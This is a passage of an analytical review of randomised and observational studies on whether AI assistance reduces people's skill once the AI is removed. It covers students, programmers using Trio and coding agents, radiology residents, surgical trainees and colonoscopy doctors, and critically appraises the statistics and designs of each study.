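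Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI might weaken persistence. People who get used to answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary thinking takes too long. People who never struggle alone may also not find out what they can do, so they give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. The experiments also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

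### Logic puzzles with a price on each clue

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 university graduates for correct answers to logic puzzles. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order using five rules. Participants worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. In two of the conditions, they could use points to get help from a simulated AI that was always right. Each request revealed the correct place of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one condition and 0.18 in the other.

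Participants in all three conditions improved. Those without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help 1.66 and those with cheap help 1.32. This order is what one would expect if easier access to help reduces learning. But the difference between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient one-sided test (p just under 0.10). By the usual two-sided test p is about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

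The groups ended up equally accurate, but people took 112 seconds per puzzle after cheap help, compared with 92 after none. In Liu's trial, people solved fewer problems after having help. The type of help may explain the difference. A clue about one object leaves five others to place, so even someone who bought several clues had to practise some of the reasoning. The small payments for correct answers may also have kept people trying.

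Wu and colleagues then asked what predicted a participant's improvement. They assumed that each person has an underlying ability, which shows up in both accuracy and speed, and modelled its change δ as

δ = α₀ + α₁θ + α₂S + random variation,

where θ is the person's initial ability and S is the average share of time on each puzzle that they spent working before asking for any help. The estimate for α₂ was positive, though only just distinguishable from zero (0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246). One more minute of solitary work during the 20-minute phase went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final test. When the researchers replaced S with the number of requests, they found no relation at all.

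These two findings are compatible. A person who thinks for 90 seconds and then buys three clues has made more requests than someone who buys one clue immediately, but has done more thinking first. The researchers conclude that what matters is how much independent reasoning people preserve. The idea is sensible and the chess trial supports it, but S is a poor measure of independent reasoning. All the time after the first clue counts as assisted, even if the participant spends it reasoning about the other five objects. People who were slow to understand the puzzles probably also asked for help sooner, and adjusting for scores on a short first test can't fully correct for that. Wu and colleagues note that the relation isn't necessarily causal.

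When the researchers used people's middle-phase scores to forecast their final scores, the forecasts were too high for those who had bought help and too low for those who hadn't. A teacher or manager who judges people by their assisted work will tend to make the same mistake.

### Forty-five days and two years later

The school, fraction and puzzle experiments all tested people on the same day. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, André Barcaui of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro reports randomly assigning 120 business students to study topics in AI either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods only. He gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

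This is a large effect, more than three times that in the Turkish trial, and irritation at losing a tool can't explain it after six weeks. But Barcaui's reported statistics imply that the comparison includes only about 85 of the 120 students. If weaker students were more likely to miss the test in one group than in the other, the result would be biased. The students also directed their own study, so the scores depend on how long they worked as well as how. Barcaui had predicted that ChatGPT users would forget faster, but the 45-day scores alone can't show whether they forgot faster or learned less in the first place.

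Barcaui's test and the follow-up in the chess trial together make it likely that the disadvantage can last for weeks. Randomised trials have hardly examined how it develops over years. The longest record comes from David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu's observational study of 26,811 Chinese pupils over 30 months, which PPC Land covered in *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. The researchers compared changes in pupils' marks after they began to use AI with changes among pupils who had not yet begun.

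Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam marks fell by 18% to 24%, an effect that took about two years to appear in full, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. The pattern looks like a larger version of the Turkish one, with better assisted work and worse exams. But pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. Pupils who turned to AI because they were losing interest in school would produce the same pattern, so these figures are weaker evidence than the trials.

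### Tutors designed to teach

A tutor designed for teaching should do better than a plain chatbot if chatbots harm learning by giving answers too readily. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model built for education, and could override its messages. Students who received this help answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by a human tutor without AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the supervised AI may have been better than human tutors alone and was probably not much worse.

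That result is encouraging because a human tutor is a more demanding comparison than a textbook. But a person was checking what the AI wrote, so it's unclear how much of the result was due to the AI. One tutor described students becoming so frustrated with the AI that they lost interest in the question and the tutor had to step in, which nobody could have done for a student working alone.

A larger trial at the University of Maryland points the other way. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates, some of whom had access to an AI tutor built into their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this was less certain. Course grades don't test what students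 can do after the AI is removed, but the result is surprising because AI help usually raises marks while students have it.

The tutor also reduced students' activity on the university's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. The chess students with the button also played fewer games. In both trials, people with more help did less of the other work that would have taught them something, which can happen even when each piece of help is good. The Turkish pupils with hints could not cut back in this way, because they practised in class for a fixed period with a teacher in the room. This may partly explain why the hint version did them no harm.

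Some office workers do better than before even once their AI is removed, and the chess students with the button improved too. The trials in this section mostly tested people who were learning or practising something that the AI could do for them, and measured any loss against other ways of spending the same lesson. A worker who already knows the job loses less by skipping an exercise, and may still learn a useful technique from the AI's work.

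## Programmers tested without their assistant

Programmers regularly have to learn new tools on the job, and an AI assistant can now handle the unfamiliar part for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial of what developers learn in that situation. The work came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to hope for the result.

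### Two tasks and a quiz

The 52 participants used the programming language Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Trio is a library, a package of ready-made code, for programs that run several jobs at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and said a quiz would follow.

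Neither group could use AI during the quiz. Anthropic's summary of the trial lists average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is large on either figure (d = 0.738, p = 0.01), but with 26 people in each group, the true effect size could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

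The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, smaller on questions about concepts, and smallest on questions about reading code. This is probably because participants without AI got more practice getting past errors themselves. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. The errors that participants without AI made also more often involved Trio's central ideas, as when they forgot to make the program wait for a result.

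The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The average probably understates the time saved, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In the chess trial, students with the answer button played fewer training games, which explained part of their disadvantage. Both groups of programmers worked on the same two tasks for about the same time, so the AI group's lower scores must come from what they did in that time.

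Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people in the no-AI condition used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the harm from AI because some of their control group is secretly using it.

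### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by what they asked the assistant and how often.

| What participants did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
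| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, similar to the control group, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. These results suggest, but don't establish, that developers can use AI and lose nothing as long as they ask for explanations.

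The table can't show that the way participants used the assistant caused their quiz scores, because they chose how to use it, as participants in the fraction experiments did. Somebody who is lost will paste in one error message after another, and would probably have done badly on the quiz without AI too. Prior skill also mattered. Within each condition, people who spent longer actively coding scored lower, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experienced programmers needing less time.

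The groups are also tiny. Judging by the reported effect size, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average of two people has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. The gap between the two sets of 12 is too large to be that kind of chance error, but its size is also suspicious. Ranking the 24 people by score and splitting the list in half would have produced a gap of roughly 33 points, yet sorting them by behaviour produced one of 37. Either behaviour predicts scores almost perfectly, or knowledge of the scores influenced how the researchers defined the categories. Anthropic says in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

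Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz.

### Later tests, and tests of writing code

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, covered seven concepts from one library, and included no code writing. Shen and Tamkin left that out so that scores wouldn't be affected by syntax errors, which a web search or an AI can correct in seconds. That makes sense if developers will mainly supervise AI-written code. But the quiz doesn't show whether the AI group could have written a Trio program on their own, that day or a month later.

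Two older experiments did require people to write code unaided. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reports on 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who spent three weeks on an introduction to Python. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned English descriptions into code. Codex solved 41 of the 45 exercises from their descriptions alone. During training, the Codex group scored 80% on writing code and the others scored 44%.

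Without Codex, that advantage disappeared, but no clear disadvantage replaced it:

| Unaided writing of code | Trained with Codex | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| One day after training | 61% | 63% |
| One week later | 59% | 50% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. A week later, the Codex group made more errors per writing task (1.58 against 0.99), but the group without Codex skipped 33% of tasks, compared with 14% for the Codex group, and skipped tasks contain no errors. Learners who had scored well on a test of basic programming concepts before training seemed to benefit from Codex. They scored 86% on the writing tasks a week later, compared with 63% for similar learners who had trained without it. Weaker learners did about equally badly whether or not they had trained with Codex.

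The course design probably protected these children. After every exercise on which they could use Codex, they had to modify the resulting program by hand, so they practiced regularly without AI. Instructors also returned incorrect work with comments. The result is encouraging for AI use in a well-supervised course, but it is little evidence of what happens when a teenager uses a chatbot alone.

For *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) taught Python to university students in two laboratory experiments, with 107 and 69 participants. Students had 45 minutes to work through short lessons and exercises, and half could consult GPT-3.5, which could solve every exercise. All the students then took a 20-minute coding test without GPT-3.5, earning one euro for each correct answer.

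AI access made no significant difference to test scores in either experiment. The estimates are precise enough that a loss of more than about one question in 20 is unlikely. An effect as big as the one in the Trio trial would have lowered scores by about three questions in 20.

The two trials' results may differ because participants used the time they saved differently. The Trio participants had two tasks and were told to hurry, so AI users who finished early stopped. Lehmann's students had to stay for the full 45 minutes, and in the second experiment those with AI got through 18 exercises on average, compared with 14 for the others. The students with AI may have learned less from each exercise but done more of them. Lehmann's students also earned a euro per correct answer, which gave them a reason to pay attention, whereas the Trio participants received a flat $150.

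Lehmann and colleagues argue that the effect of AI depends on whether students use it to replace their own work, by asking for solutions, or to support it, by asking for explanations. The laboratory's computers happened to block copying and pasting during the first experiment, and the researchers allowed it in the second. Students then asked for many more solutions but did not ask for more explanations. They made 42% of the solution requests without having tried the exercise. Blocking copy and paste may therefore be worthwhile, even though retyping code teaches nothing, because it discourages students from asking for solutions.

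The claim that asking for solutions reduces understanding has weaker support. With copy and paste available, AI users completed more exercises, but their total test scores hardly changed. They scored 1.4 questions lower only after an adjustment for the number of exercises completed, including those the AI solved. A student who pasted AI solutions to 18 exercises will know less than one who solved 18 alone, because the second student is probably a better programmer. The adjustment therefore makes AI use look harmful even if the first student learned as much as she would have without it.

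The same researchers also studied homework by 113 students on two Dutch programming courses in 2023. Students whose earlier answers resembled ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions, and this held when the researchers used ChatGPT's outages to test whether using it was the cause. But their estimate that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later grades by 6 points out of 100 is hard to believe, because ten such answers would lower them by 60 points, and the average homework grade was 95. Students could also use ChatGPT on the later questions, so the study did not test what they could do without it.

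A more recent experiment partly addresses the objection about timing. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 55 computer science students three short C programming tasks to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The students then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code, and the same ten again 48 hours later.

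| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The gap was as large after two days as at the start, so it was not a passing effect of having just lost the tool. ChatGPT users apparently took in less and then forgot at the same rate as everyone else. But many of the questions were about details of the particular programs, and a student can forget those details and still be a better programmer for having written the programs. The first round of questions also gave students practice for the second. The experiment shows that a difference like the one in the Trio trial can last for two days, but it doesn't show that the difference affects the next program a student writes.

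### When an agent writes the program

In all these experiments, people used an assistant that supplied code on request. A coding agent edits the user's files itself, so it can build a whole program while the user describes what they want and reviews the result. Shen and Tamkin predicted that agents would reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people would have even less to do. In two experiments from 2026, people built something with AI that wrote directly into their project, then lost access to it.

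Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The researchers chose this comparison partly because a ban on all AI is hard to enforce.

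Agent users built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (d above 0.8). Beginners with an agent produced games as good as those of stronger programmers but understood them less well. The gap appeared in three of the four question types, but not in questions about how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to real maintenance work.

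For the final task, everyone had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, to their own game, using only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. After adjusting for the quality of that code, Balepur and colleagues found that the former agent users did worse, and concluded that weak understanding held them back. This adjustment has much the same flaw as Lehmann's. Almost anyone could produce a good game with the agent, but only a capable programmer could do so with the chatbot, and the short background quiz probably didn't capture all of that difference in ability. The comprehension result is solid, but the extension task doesn't show that agent users had become less able to program.

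*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) studied 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses as they worked with React, a web-page library that none had used professionally. One group wrote the code by hand. Another used an editor in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated code and inserted it into their files. A third used the same editor but had to explain in their own words why each piece of generated code worked before they could keep it. A second AI graded each explanation and asked guiding questions if it was too shallow.

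Both AI groups built equally good programs. They then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code. If the three groups were the same size, 20 of the 26 people in the first group failed and 10 of the 26 in the second.

This experiment is better evidence for the value of explanation than the six groups in the Trio trial, because the experimenter, not the participants, decided who had to explain. It also tested whether people could do the work, not only whether they could answer questions about it. But the 77% and 39% compare two ways of using AI, so they don't show how much worse either was than coding by hand. The requirement to explain may also have worked just by making people read code they would otherwise have accepted unread. In Balepur's experiment, agent users who approved changes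 file by file understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, though they had also scored higher on the background quiz.

Researchers have tested people after taking away their coding agents, but within the same session and mostly on the program they had just built. A developer who can't explain a website that an agent wrote may still be able to write one without help.

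### Contest programmers over several years

Contest records track programmers over a longer period, as tournament records do for chess and Go players. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Some reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

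Nobody recorded who practised with AI, so Yao inferred it from a pattern of solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem and doing less rapid debugging. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, gaining about 18 fewer rating points (6% of the average gain) for each standard deviation. There was no clear relation among users who had reached the two supervised contests. At the collegiate finals, teams whose members had moved further towards the pattern scored somewhat higher if those members had taken up Codeforces in the AI era (p = 0.055).

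Yao suggests that AI replaces practice for most users but supports it for the few who qualify for elite contests. That is plausible, but someone who practises on problems that are too easy will also solve them at the first attempt and improve slowly, even without AI. Codeforces doesn't supervise its own contests either, so its ratings may include assisted performance. The collegiate finals do test contestants without AI, but the qualifying rounds also ban it. Anyone whose skills had suffered badly from AI would probably have been eliminated in those rounds, so the finals can't show how common such harm is.

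### Failing to learn, and forgetting

The harm in these programming experiments is never-skilling, which means failing to learn a skill in the first place. More than half the participants in the Trio trial had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes it as a study of mostly junior engineers. But they were new to Trio, and those with AI scored lower at every level of experience, so they learned less about the tool than they would have without AI.

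None of these experiments tested deskilling. That would require testing developers unaided before they start using an agent and again after months of relying on it, with a comparison group that keeps writing code by hand. Records of AI use at work can't replace such a test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show people using skills they already have and reveal little about whether new ones are forming.

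Interviews suggest that junior developers worry about their learning. Most of those in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learn more shallowly with AI than they would by reading and trial and error. One expected never to be as good as someone who "grew up without artificial intelligence". These are impressions rather than test results, and learners often misjudge how much they have learned. Lehmann's students who used AI overestimated their learning, but the Trio participants who used AI reported learning less than the control group did, and they had in fact learned less.

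In programming, the two kinds of harm may be hard to tell apart over a career. Languages and libraries go out of use, so a developer has to keep learning to stay competent. If she lets an agent handle each new library, she may remember everything she knew ten years ago and still understand less and less of the code she is responsible for. This would look like lost skill to her employer, even though she would still pass a test of her old knowledge.

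## Medical trainees tested after AI support ends

Radiology residents, who are doctors training to interpret medical images, learn largely by reading scans. Software can now mark suspicious areas for them, so they could learn less from each scan, just as the programmers who finished their tasks with AI learned less about the tool they were using. Researchers have tested this in small trials, mostly with AI that is not superhuman.

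### Better readings that lasted only as long as the software

An experiment published in 2023 is the clearest case of borrowed performance. Eight residents each read 500 chest X-rays, looking for five abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs. After the first 150, the researchers divided the residents into two groups of similar ability and experience. One group read the next 200 with detection software as a second reader, which usually means the doctor looks first and then checks the software's marks. The other group read the same 200 alone. Everyone read the last 150 without AI.

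| | AI group, using AI | Control, same X-rays | AI group, AI removed | Control, same X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 53% | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Specificity | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormalities that residents found. Specificity is the share of absent abnormalities that they left unreported. Accuracy combines the two and is the least useful of the three here, because about four in five possible findings were absent. A resident who called every X-ray normal would have been about 80% accurate.

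The AI group lost its 10-point gain in sensitivity once it no longer had the software. The control group also improved little, scoring 43% on the second set and 46% on the third, compared with a median of 43% for all eight residents at the start. The sets may have differed in difficulty, but reading a few hundred X-rays seems to have taught these residents very little, with or without AI. Unlike the programmers, the AI group did not clearly fall behind people who had practised alone.

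The experiment is too small to rule out modest effects. Even if every reading counted as independent, the AI group's final sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse to 4 points better than the other group's, so the residents didn't keep the whole 10-point gain. The real uncertainty is larger, because each group had only four people and individual sensitivity at the start ranged from 35% to 57%. Two hundred X-rays are also a small part of a resident's training. A newer detector would probably raise assisted scores further, but residents might not learn any more from it if it still only marked what it had found.

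### Two trials in which AI did teach

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports the opposite result for cancer diagnosis. Participants who had full AI help on 15 cases and then lost it were right on 87.7% of later cases, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had it. A third group, whose AI only highlighted the nodule and estimated the probability that it was malignant, scored 82.4%. The full version also pointed out diagnostic features, which seems to have roughly doubled the benefit.

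The difference in tasks may explain why these participants learned and the residents did not. Someone who sees 15 highlighted nodules, each with a probability of cancer, can quickly form an idea of what a malignant one looks like. Finding five kinds of abnormality anywhere on a chest X-ray takes more searching, and a few hundred marked examples may not make someone better at searching.

In *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI in a month-long course. They taught 12 residents at a hospital in Ningbo, China, to grade breast lumps on ultrasound images using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely a lump is to be cancer. After a day of teaching and a first test, the residents drew lots for one of three ways to study 100 cases. All three groups had 20 hours and could see which lumps were cancer.

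| How residents studied | First test (out of 100) | Second test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with experts' written reports | 30 | 38 |
| With AI | 28 | 52 |
| Three hours with experts, then alone | 32 | 54 |

The AI group almost certainly took the second test without AI, although the paper doesn't say so outright. The flow chart shows the software only during the month of study, followed by a single test for everyone. The scores also suggest this. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the software's agreement with the experts was at least 0.63, while the AI-taught residents' agreement was only 0.41 on the second test. The residents would probably have come closer to the experts if they could have copied the software's grades.

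The result is encouraging but imprecise. With four people in each group, the true advantage of studying with AI over studying alone could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 marks. The residents also started near the bottom of the scale, scoring no better than the roughly 32 marks they would have earned by giving every lump the most common grade.

It is also unclear why the AI helped so much, because the residents who studied alone could see the experts' grades and descriptions. The software measured six features of each lump, such as its shape and margin, which may have made the grading rules easier to learn. Residents may also have worked harder with a new tool. The second test came at the end of the month of study, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

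### Scores taken with the AI still on

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents in Brescia, Italy, scored lung damage on a scale of 0 to 18 in 150 X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on screen. The AI had been more accurate than radiologists at this narrow task, so the study is one of the few medical experiments with an AI stronger than the typical specialist.

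When AI was optional, residents asked for it in 70% of cases. They made significantly fewer errors both when AI was optional and when it was always shown. Agreement among the eight residents, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with optional AI and 0.81 when it was always shown.

These results measure performance with AI help. Eight people who copied the same number from a screen would agree perfectly, but they might have learned nothing. The experiment didn't test participants again without the AI, and it had no control group that practiced without it.

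Savardi and colleagues also looked at what residents did when the AI was wrong, and treated this as a measure of resilience to deskilling. When the AI was off by 2 to 3 points, residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was off by more than 3, they mostly stopped following it. This shows they could spot gross mistakes that day, but not that they would keep the skill over time. The smaller mistakes are more worrying, because a trainee who absorbs them would be mis-skilled. However, difficult X-rays may have misled both the AI and the residents.

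Other promising results also come from trainees who still had AI support. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of RADHawk, a program that recommends relevant knowledge to residents while they write reports. It improved accuracy scores by 14% and saved 162 seconds per case while residents were using it.

*Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* reports the gain from studying cases separately from the gain from having an AI available. Twenty-six inexperienced readers improved from 0.679 to 0.713 on a measure of diagnostic performance after studying 3,000 cases online, and to 0.758 when they could also see an AI's results. The second gain was slightly larger, but nobody tested whether any of it remained afterwards.

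### Learning from an AI's inconsistencies

Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, used an AI's inconsistent grades to teach residents. The software graded thyroid nodules from one ultrasound image at a time, so it could grade the same nodule differently from different angles. In a 90-minute class, a teacher showed 26 residents these disagreements and had them work out which view best represented the nodule. Another 26 residents, assigned at random, discussed the same 20 cases with the same teacher but without the AI's output. Both groups then graded new cases without AI.

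| Correct out of 20 | Class with AI output | Ordinary class |
|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Immediately after | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Four weeks later | 12.5 | 11.7 |

The lead shrank from 1.7 cases on the day of the class to 0.7 at the later test, when it was no longer statistically significant (95% interval −0.1 to 1.6). Some of the benefit may well have lasted, since the residents taught with AI output still scored higher than they had at the start.

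The AI may not have been necessary, because the teacher also gave the first group a step-by-step method for comparing views and justifying a choice, which the ordinary class did not get. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the AI. A teacher could presumably present the method with two conflicting images and no software.

### AI coaches in simulated surgery

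In a surgical simulator, the trainee performs the whole operation and the AI comments on it. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 97 medical students to three kinds of coaching. Each student removed a simulated brain tumour five times for practice, then performed a more realistic operation without feedback.

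For one group, a program compared each student's performance with an expert's five times a second. If the student strayed too far for at least a second, it spoke an instruction, such as to use less force. Afterwards, it played back clips of the student's errors. A senior neurosurgery resident coached the second group in person. The third group saw only their scores after each attempt, compared with expert benchmarks.

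The paper's main claim is that AI coaching led to better performance than the other two methods. That result comes from the fifth practice attempt, when the AI was still giving instructions. On the final operation, which the AI scored from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), trainees averaged −0.23 after AI coaching, −0.26 after human coaching and −0.34 after scores alone. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

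Two experts also rated videos of the final operation without knowing how each student had trained. On their seven-point scale, AI-coached students scored 4.30, human-coached students 4.11 and the scores-only group 3.47. The difference between the AI-coached and scores-only groups was statistically significant. AI coaching therefore compares better on the experts' ratings than on the AI's own scale, even though the AI had coached students on what its scale measured. But the two experts' ratings were only weakly correlated with each other (0.26). Most likely, the AI was about as good as a human coach for beginners, and perhaps better than scores alone.

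Human-coached students pressed too hard with one of their instruments, probably because an observer can't see how much force a student is using. The simulator measures that force directly. The AI can miss mistakes too, since a student can handle the instruments correctly and still leave too much of the tumour behind.

An earlier trial with 70 students, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, found that those taught by an AI tutor performed better than those taught by a remote expert or given no feedback. Yilmaz and colleagues caution that remote instruction may be a poor substitute for in-person teaching by a surgeon. Their own session lasted 90 minutes with no later test, so it can't show whether AI coaching produces lasting skill.

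### A month after studying with a chatbot

In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tested second-year medical students in India who had spent an hour studying one family of antibiotics with textbooks and an hour studying another with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. In supervised tests a month later, the students averaged 7.8 marks out of 30 on the textbook topic and 15.5 on the AI topic.

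That is a difference of a full standard deviation in favour of AI, whereas Brazilian business students who studied with ChatGPT remembered less 45 days later than those who studied without it. The Brazilian trial is better evidence because it was randomised. In the Indian study, every student studied one topic with textbooks and then a different topic with AI. Before starting the AI topic, they had taken the one-week and one-month tests on the first topic, so they knew which tests to expect and could revise. Marks in the one-month test were twice as spread out for the AI topic, as one would expect if only some students had revised. Padmavathi and colleagues say that their results don't establish that AI caused the improvement.

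*Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education* reports that students' gains on difficult multiple-choice questions were still present after one and three months, and were larger among weaker students. Teachers supervised the sessions, which required students to recall what they had learned. Recall practice strengthens memory even without AI, so ChatGPT may account for only part of the gains.

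### Tools for diagnosis and tools for teaching

A diagnostic tool needs to help a doctor reach the right answer about her current patient, whereas a teaching tool should help her with the next one, when she may not have it. The chest X-ray detector was a diagnostic tool, and its benefit disappeared when it was removed. In the breast and thyroid courses, residents could check their answers against the actual diagnosis or had a teacher who made them explain their choices, and they did better on unaided tests.

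A tool's purpose can't explain everything, though. The reduced help in *Tool and Trainer?* was much like what a diagnostic tool provides, and people still learned from it. Making learners try first isn't enough either. The chest X-ray residents probably looked at the images before they saw the software's marks, just as chess students tried first in the version of the app they learned most from. But the chess app showed students whether they had found the best move. The X-ray software can be wrong, so a resident who disagrees with it still has to find out the correct reading.

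None of these trials shows never-skilling, but they followed trainees for a few months at most, and the worry is about years of training in which AI reads every scan first. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in patient care until they have basic clinical competence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance helps beginners but can hinder them once they know more. That finding seems to support the opposite approach.

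The two ideas are compatible if beginners learn from AI that teaches but do their early diagnostic work without AI that gives them answers. This would be worse for patients, however. Residents who used the detector in the chest X-ray experiment found 431 of 816 abnormalities, while their colleagues without it found 349. A hospital that withheld such a tool from junior doctors would need a specialist to check their readings.

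Long-term evidence is scarce. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses up to August 2026. Only one of the nine studies he appraised in detail examined unaided skill after AI use, and it involved experienced doctors performing colonoscopies. He chose studies by judgement and did not aim to find them all. Li and colleagues propose comparing how residents trained with and without AI read cases unaided, and checking whether any gains last six to twelve months after training.

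## Experienced doctors working without AI after months of using it

Most research on whether AI makes experienced doctors lose skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them.

Doctors push the tube to the far end of the bowel and inspect the lining as they slowly pull it back. Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, meaning any growth on the lining, whether or not it is an adenoma. The German system EndoMind, for example, draws a blue rectangle around it (heise online, *Colonoscopy study*). The doctor decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and what to do about it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to look behind the folds.

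Trials of AI software for colonoscopy test it together with a doctor, so they don't show that the software alone beats an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. Experienced doctors may gain less, as a randomised trial in German private practices found no benefit for them.

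The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The minimum for screening is 25% in European guidelines and 35% in American ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. The paper also cites an estimate that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas.

Missed adenomas matter because some become cancers before the next examination. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a large study in which each percentage-point increase in detection was associated with a 3% lower risk of such a cancer. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* reports later cancers in 557 of 38,784 patients (1.4%) at hospitals with low detection rates and 146 of 50,010 (0.3%) at hospitals with high rates. Detection improved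 greatly during that programme, so patients at the low-detection hospitals were probably followed for longer, which exaggerates the difference.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

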